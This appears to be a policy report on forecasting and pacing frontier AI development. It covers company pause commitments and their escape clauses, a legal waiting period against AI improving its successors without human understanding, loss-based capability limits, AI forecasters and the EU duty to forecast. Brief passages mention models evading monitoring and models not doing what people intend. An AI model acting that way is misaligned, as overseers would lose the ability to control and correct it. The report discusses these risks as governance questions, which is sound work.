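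OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar escape clauses, which depended on what other developers did. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework required adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during development if the capability was "Critical". But OpenAI could adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. On paper, OpenAI's thresholds were more binding than Google DeepMind's.

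Google DeepMind's 2025 framework included a short-range forecast. Its tests had an "alert threshold", set at the point where a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of testing. The threshold accounts for the interval between tests, which Anthropic had lengthened for its own models, but not for how many months the safeguards will take to build.

Karnofsky thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, and he does not think companies are waiting for someone else to stop first. He also rejected leaving the promise to pause in place and invoking the escape clause when necessary. He expected that nobody would react, and that other companies would learn they could drop such promises as soon as they became inconvenient.

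Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They value the Risk Reports, especially because these can cover models used only inside the company, but they fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the reports. They also point out that if only regulation can solve the problem of rivals, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it.

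### What better forecasts could have changed

Anthropic could have discovered the unreachable security targets much earlier by comparing when it expected to need the protection with how long the protection would take to build. Suppose a company thinks a level of protection will take five years to build and that there is a 50% chance of needing it within two. It then has at least an even chance of having to either pause for three years or more or break its promise. That is a strong reason to start building at once, promise something else, or warn the public before customers and regulators rely on the promise.

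Karnofsky had doubted from the start that companies could stop state-backed thieves if powerful AI arrived soon. He hoped the companies would find a way, and that they would object to any target they couldn't meet. A written forecast might have forced a discussion in 2023 about whether they could meet the targets.

Forecasters could also have questioned the policy's political assumptions. He now thinks that he and METR overestimated governments' willingness to act. A useful question in 2023 would have been "Will federal law require the developers of the most advanced models to have these safeguards by the end of 2026?" If the answer was 10%, a company whose promise depended on such a law to succeed needed a second plan for the 90% chance that the law wouldn't be in place.

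Before paying for a trial, the company could likewise have asked forecasters how likely the result was to put the risk clearly above or below the threshold. If they had said 15%, the policy should have stated in advance what would happen after an unclear result.

Better forecasts would not have changed the commercial pressure. A company that has a reason to find its models harmless also has a reason to prefer forecasters who expect them to be harmless, which is an argument for using independent forecasters. Anthropic could have learned from a forecast that a rival would carry on, but the forecast could not have stopped the rival, and Anthropic would still have had to decide how much risk to impose on the public to keep up.

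### A legal waiting period

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI development to slow down. On 18 November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what such "pacing" meant or how it would work, and warned that policymakers might choose a flawed version if this wasn't clarified. Twelve days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation.

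One proposed law resembles Anthropic's old policy. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises it as blocking the training or use of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Every leading American developer would face the same rule, so the proposal partly answers the criticism that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation.

The waiting period, a newer idea, is meant to prevent AI models from building their own successors without human intervention or understanding, which Amodei calls "full" recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

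This automatic trigger avoids some of the trouble Anthropic had with its thresholds. Nobody has to show that the model is dangerous before the wait begins, so the grey zone does not matter at that stage. Developers would also have less reason to hide a capability that would delay them by two months than one that might stop them for years.

The wait gives people time to study the model but doesn't determine what they should do with the results. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, which might just fit into 14 days. The eight-week laboratory trial would take up nearly all of a 60-day wait, even if the researchers had recruited everyone beforehand. If the evidence was still unclear on day 60, the agency would be back in the grey zone and would have to decide whether to extend the wait. The law should therefore specify whether use begins automatically when time runs out or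 only with the agency's approval.

### What counts as "significantly more capable"

A waiting period needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI had proposed one eight days before Amodei's essay. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. The loss is low when the model gives high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

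loss = −average of ln(probability given to the correct next token)

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, extrapolates from recent progress that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His proposal therefore includes a forecast, but without a probability.

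In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), risk researcher David Manheim explains that loss per token is hard to compare between companies because Anthropic divides each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 90 on the same passage. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.50, respectively. Only the second model would seem to have gone far beyond the limit. Regulators could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the passage.

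Other problems are harder to fix. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not reflect what the model learns in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks and is rewarded for doing well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, gives his figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, though it is the weaker model.

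Kaplan also warns that a company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, while shifting effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that do not do what people intend. He would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have an interest in the choice of measure, but Kaplan's objection is convincing regardless, because a capability threshold that ignores a whole stage of training will miss real gains.

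Loss could still be a useful early indicator. If a company's plans imply an unusually low loss, the agency could book testers before training finishes, then use tests of the finished model to decide whether the wait applies.

The agency would also have to choose what to compare each new model with. Suppose the wait applies to any model that scores at least 10 points higher than the one before. A company could release three models, each 4 points better than the last, and gain 12 points without waiting. To prevent this, the law could require the agency to compare every new model with the last one that completed a waiting period.

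### How much time the wait would buy

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every small improvement in the models, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait.

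The AI Futures Project's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter, so a domestic law would not be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

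Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models whose safety has not kept up. Such a limit does not require anyone to judge whether a particular model is safe. He accepts that letting governments block models will inevitably lead to disputed judgements about individual models, but he still thinks governments should have that power because the alternative is to trust the companies.

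Anthropic has also adopted a wait, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. The exemption is sensible, though some work will be hard to classify. A model that helps staff run safety experiments twice as fast may also produce tools that speed up all their other experiments.

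The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point at which Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Even if no progress happened during the waits, they would add 6 × 14 = 84 days. By the same arithmetic, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Lifland's much lower estimates suggest that 84 days is generous. In his model, keeping up the 14-day wait throughout would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

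Häggström's main objection is moral. He believes that a company on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do, and he criticises Amodei for not adopting the longer wait without assurances from them. Karnofsky responds to this kind of argument by saying that a company that stopped alone today would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff, though he accepts that stopping alone might be right in future. The disagreement depends partly on questions that forecasters could address, such as how likely governments would be to act within a year if Anthropic stopped and if it carried on. But the answers would not change the mind of someone who thinks it is wrong to take any part in building a system that could destroy the world.

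### The delay that no threshold required

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models. Parekh adds that the pause will last until the classifiers that detect misuse improve, and that more than a hundred technical staff are moving to safety and security work.

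Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had said he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the old one. The delay does not contradict him. Amodei presented it as a voluntary experiment and said no incident had caused it. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors did not seem to mind a short delay, though a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

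Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." This sets a date for reviewing progress but no standard for judging it. Anthropic could publish a standard before January, such as the share of simulated thefts its security team must stop, and name an outsider to check the figure. The public would then know if the company started training without meeting the standard.

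## Choosing the forecasters and checking their record

The hypothetical company needs a forecast, made on 1 January 2027, of what its testers will find on 1 July. Its own researchers know the model best, but their shares may lose value if the forecast is alarming. Outside forecasters usually have less to lose, but they also know less about the model.

| Forecaster | What they know | Interest in the answer | Record |
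|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Unpublished tests and training plans | Strong, through pay, shares and pride | Usually none that outsiders can check |
| Outside experts | The science, but mostly from published results | Some have public positions to defend | Thin |
| Superforecasters | Public evidence, and how often similar things happen | Weak | Long, but mostly on short-term questions |
| Prediction markets | Whatever the traders know | Traders want a profit, but a rich one can push the price | Good where many people trade |
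| AI models | Public evidence, or company files if they have access | Unclear, since AI companies train them | Growing fast, but mostly on short-term questions |

Suppose the specialist panel has just raised an alarm about an early version of the model, and this raises the probability of danger from 30% to 63%. The staff know this, but they are under the kind of pressure Karnofsky felt at Anthropic, and they report 32%, about half the true figure. A superforecaster who has not heard about the alarm says 30%. The company reviews its full programme at 35%, so neither forecast would lead to a review.

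The staff's forecast is still more useful, because it would have been only 5% without the alarm, whereas the superforecaster would have said 30% either way. If the company's records show that events its staff put at 30% happen about 60% of the time, the company can correct their figures. The correction works only while staff keep forecasting the same way, and they may lower their figures further if they know someone doubles them. It would be safer to let several superforecasters read the test results under a confidentiality agreement, with staff answering questions but not voting. Abaluck's AI evaluators would have similar access.

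People who know a subject well don't necessarily forecast it well. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI researchers lack forecasting expertise, superforecasters lack AI expertise, and no evidence shows how much weight each group deserves. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. They also cite a 2025 trial by METR in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools have changed since, but the trial is a reason not to rely on insiders' impressions of their own work.

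A prediction market needs enough people trading on each question. Abaluck mentions that AI companies could run internal markets and give employees money they must use to trade. This would bring in people who know about a problem but would not raise it in a meeting. However, if the price can trigger a $40 million programme, a manager who opposes the programme has good reason to spend a few thousand dollars pushing the price down. Markets are also unsuited to the worst outcomes, because nobody can collect a winning bet on human extinction.

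The company should combine its forecasters' answers in a way that no single person can easily manipulate, such as by taking the median. Suppose five forecasters say 20%, 22%, 25%, 28% and 30%. Both the average and the median are 25%. If the last forecaster wants the programme to go ahead and says 95%, the average rises to 38% and triggers the review, while the median stays at 25%. However, the median does not protect against a mistake that most of the forecasters share.

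### Whether AI models match superforecasters

AI models can answer hundreds of questions every week, so they would suit a trigger that needs frequent updates. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, the main test of the models' accuracy against superforecasters. The benchmark's questions come from regular data series, such as share prices, and from prediction platforms.

*AIA Forecaster* (Stadie, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reported that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater had equalled superforecasters on ForecastBench. The system searches the news, has a supervising AI reconcile several forecasts of the same event, and then corrects for known biases in the models. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, found that none it examined had ruled out luck or leakage, where a model forecasting a past event comes across the answer. In one case the AI's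 Brier score was 0.108, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111, on questions that had already resolved.

ForecastBench's public tournament avoids most leakage by asking about the future. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about 41% of the time. This gives no reason to think either is better, but it doesn't prove they are equal. The same month, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best humans were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six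 months.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024, mostly working alone and with little chance to update their forecasts. The institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, and agrees that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

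Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current price on questions from prediction platforms, and forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster had improved on the price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price and none clearly beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, so this objection counts against both.

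A Financial Times test of US interest rate forecasts, described by Good Judgment, had a similar result. The AI system did as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. A week before the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but someone who always rounds 92% up to 100% would also be right most of the time.

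On short-term questions with plenty of public evidence, the best AI systems are probably about as accurate as a superforecaster working alone. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many superforecasters think AI does well on topics with a lot of data, such as finance or sport, and less well on geopolitics, where there is little.

Forecasters can't answer the company's question about a laboratory trial by copying a market price or extending a long data series, so the company should hold its own contest. It could give AI systems and superforecasters the same files and ask both to predict the results of its next twenty internal tests. It should use the first ten to pick the winner and the other ten to measure the winner's accuracy, because the top scorer in any large contest is partly lucky. If 527 forecasters were all exactly as good as the market,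 about 26 would still pass a test that one in twenty passes by chance. When Abaluck compared AI models, he similarly chose the best one from earlier results and then tested it on later questions.

### A weekly forecast of catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, on 11 September 2026. The dashboard uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general AI capability, with no more than one from each model family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Every week each model searches the web and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

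The Forecasting Research Institute compared the launch forecasts with those of its human experts, who had answered similar questions in May and June about catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity:

| Catastrophe | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
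| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

If a government had decided to open a review when the risk from AI by 2050 passed 4%, the AI models' forecast would have triggered the review, but the experts' forecast would not. The decision would have depended on which group the government used, and neither has a record of forecasting catastrophes that would justify choosing it.

The dashboard also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI, with levels such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

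For its conditional forecasts, the institute first asks each model to predict the top score on the capabilities index in six months. In September, the median prediction for 10 March 2027 was 176. Each model then forecasts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 assuming faster progress than it predicted, with a score that it gave only a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Assuming faster progress multiplied the forecast risk by 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. Nobody will be able to check that multiplier, but anyone will be able to compare the prediction of 176 with the actual score in March, and a government could use that score to decide when to look at the risk again.

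A trigger tied to the dashboard would need protection against changes in the panel. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. Suppose the other two models gave 5.5% and 6.5%, which makes the median 6%. If a new model with a forecast of 7% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise to 6.75% even though nothing had become more dangerous. The institute could run the old and new panels side by side for a month to show readers how much of a change comes from the replacement.

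All four models also come from two companies whose products are part of the risk. There is no evidence that either company has trained its models to understate or exaggerate the danger, but a regulator should want some forecasters from elsewhere.

### The European duty to forecast

Some AI companies already have to forecast their own models' capabilities. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that the European Commission accepts as adequate for this purpose. Signing the code is voluntary, so a company may comply by other means.

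Under the code, each company defines risk tiers, which are levels of danger usually based on what a model can do. Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* then requires the company to estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model above the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimates may be time ranges or probability distributions, and the company must justify them and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

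The same measure requires a general description of the safeguards for each tier, but it does not require companies to state how long the safeguards take to build. A company could report an even chance of reaching the next tier within eight months and describe safeguards that take nine, and no one would have to notice that the safeguards might be late. Adding the lead time would make the estimate useful for deciding when to start building them.

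The public can see little of what companies have estimated. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, has a heading for estimated timelines to higher tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but its table of contents lists no section on timelines. The document is a public summary of a longer framework, so OpenAI may have given its estimates to regulators privately.

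The code also lets companies draw on "aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers". A plan discussed in March 2026 would pool the industry's forecasts anonymously, so that companies could be frank without revealing their plans to rivals. But suppose five companies expect to reach a dangerous tier in 6, 9, 12, 24 and 36 months. The published median would be 12 months, and the regulator would not know which company needed safeguards within six months. The regulator should therefore see each company's estimate, even if the public sees only the median.

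Pooling would also require a common definition of the tiers, since one company's third tier might be equivalent to another's second. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that companies still partly set their own criteria, which makes them hard to compare.

The plan may not have advanced much. The companies that signed the code meet in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, an account of the taskforce's July meeting, does not mention pooled forecasts. The taskforce did discuss escape clauses based on rivals' conduct, which the AI Office wants companies to use only in exceptional circumstances.

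The AI Office can now ask about missing or careless estimates. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrections. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also needs people who can judge the answers. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following developments at the frontier of AI. They recommended a foresight unit, which would be well suited to reading these forecasts.

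### When a heeded warning looks like a false alarm

A forecast can score worse because people acted on it. For example, a forecaster might correctly tell a hundred companies that each has a 30% chance of a serious incident if it does nothing. If they all then adopt safeguards that cut the chance to 3%, three incidents will happen on average instead of thirty.

Someone who compares the 30% forecast with the three incidents will conclude that the forecaster exaggerated tenfold. The Brier scores make the same mistake:

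- forecaster who said 30%: (0.03 × 0.7²) + (0.97 × 0.3²) = 0.102
- forecaster who said 3%: (0.03 × 0.97²) + (0.97 × 0.03²) = 0.029

The second forecaster has the lower score and so appears to be more accurate. But if the companies had believed that forecaster about the danger of doing nothing, they would not have acted, and 30 would have had an incident. Of the 97 companies that had no incident, 27 avoided one because of the safeguards and 70 would not have had one anyway, but nobody can tell which companies belong to which group.

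The best remedy is to score an event that the response does not change. The invented company's safeguards make a dangerous model harder to misuse, but the testers measure what the model can do without them. The company can therefore score its January forecast in July whether or not it started the programme. It has to cancel the question only if it changes how it trains the model, for example by removing virology papers from the training data.

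Some decisions have no such event. A government considering a pause can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. If it always pauses when the forecast for carrying on is above 35%, it can test only forecasts of 35% or less. Even after ten pauses on forecasts of 60%, it would not know whether those forecasts were accurate.

Forecasters may also factor in the expected response from the start, which can make a forecast too low to trigger that response. In the Forecasting Research Institute's expert survey, some respondents gave low forecasts partly because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

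### Paying forecasters to be honest

Paying forecasters for accuracy can go wrong when their forecasts decide what happens next. Suppose the company will build one of two filters for dangerous requests, A or B, and will choose the one its forecaster says is more likely to pass a safety test. She believes A has a 70% chance of passing and B has a 10% chance. The company pays her $1,000 × (1 − Brier score) for her forecast about the filter it builds. It can't score her forecast about the other filter, because nobody will test that one.

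- If she is honest, the company builds A. Her average Brier score is 0.21, and she earns $790 on average.
- If she says that A has only a 5% chance, the company builds B. Her average Brier score is 0.09, and she earns $910.

A forecaster who is paid for accuracy can earn more by steering a company towards a filter that will almost certainly fail than towards one that will probably work, because the failure is easier to predict. Traders have the same temptation in a decision market, where people bet on the result of each option and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose.

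Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a decision market can guarantee honest incentives only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts. The payment must also be larger for options that were unlikely to be chosen. In the example, the company could build the filter with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time, and divide the forecaster's pay by the probability of the choice it made. A filter with a 10% chance then pays ten times as much, which exactly makes up for how seldom the company builds it. Her average pay becomes:

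$1,000 × [(1 − average score for A) + (1 − average score for B)]

Her pay no longer depends on which filter the company favours. She earns $1,700 on average if she is honest about both filters, and about $1,278 if she forecasts 5% for filter A.

This method keeps forecasters honest only if the company sometimes actually carries out the option it believes is worse. Building the worse filter one time in ten is a nuisance, but releasing a model that everyone thinks is dangerous because a random number came up would be indefensible. Making the chance very small doesn't solve the problem. At one in a thousand, the company would have to multiply the payment by a thousand, to as much as $1 million, and would still be deliberately risking other people's lives.

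Choosing at random also doesn't remove forecasters' interests outside the contract. An employee with $500,000 in shares will not risk them for a $1,000 prize. So for large decisions, the company should pay independent forecasters a fixed fee and base any bonus on questions whose answers the decision cannot affect. It can still choose at random in small, reversible matters, such as which filter to try first on harmless test requests.

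### A routine for checking the system

The company should record each forecast before the result is known, together with what it did in response. After four models, its log might look like this:

| Model | Forecast of the capability | Action | Test result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | None | Absent | Correctly left alone |
| Second | 12% | First step | Absent | False alarm |
| Third | 40% | Full programme | Present | Correct alarm |
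| Fourth | 4% | None | Present | Miss |

The forecasts add up to 0.59, so the company should have expected fewer than one dangerous model, but two were dangerous. A calibrated forecaster would see two or more about 8% of the time. That is unlikely enough to justify looking for a mistake, but not dismissing the forecaster.

Four results are too few to judge a forecaster by, so the company should also score forecasts of more frequent events, such as test scores, successful jailbreaks and the dates on which parts of the safeguards are finished. If it collects twenty separate events to which its forecasters gave 10%, and they are right, about two should happen, and there is only a 4% chance that five or more will. If the true probability is 30%, that chance is 76%. Telling 1% from 3% in the same way would take about two hundred events, so a good record at 10% is weak evidence that a forecast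 of 0.5% is accurate.

The company should compare its false alarms with the number it expected. If it starts ten full programmes on forecasts that average 50%, and those forecasts are right, nine or more of the programmes will prove unnecessary only about 1% of the time. A count of nine would therefore justify replacing the forecasters or correcting their figures. Few companies will start ten programmes, which is another reason for regulators to pool the records. The company should also investigate each miss individually.

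Someone other than the head of safety should keep the log. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies following the code must divide four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The head of safety could own the risk and run the response, and an assurance team reporting to the board could check the scores and count the alarms.

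The company should also rehearse its response once a year. The board announces, as a drill, that the forecast has passed 5%, and the safety team has to find the $5 million, book the laboratory and call the engineers. If the laboratory's contract takes six weeks to sign and nobody had allowed for this, the company should start watching the forecast sixteen and a half months before release instead of fifteen. A rehearsal can reveal problems like the Red Cross's late payment in Djibouti before a real trigger.

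Finally, because costs and lead times change, the company should revise its thresholds on a fixed date published in advance, such as 1 July each year. If the cost of the full programme fell from $40 million to $20 million and the other figures stayed the same, the threshold for starting it would fall from 35% to 15%. A company that never revised its threshold would still be waiting at a forecast of 25%, when it should already have started. A fixed date also makes it harder to raise a threshold just as a forecast approaches it.
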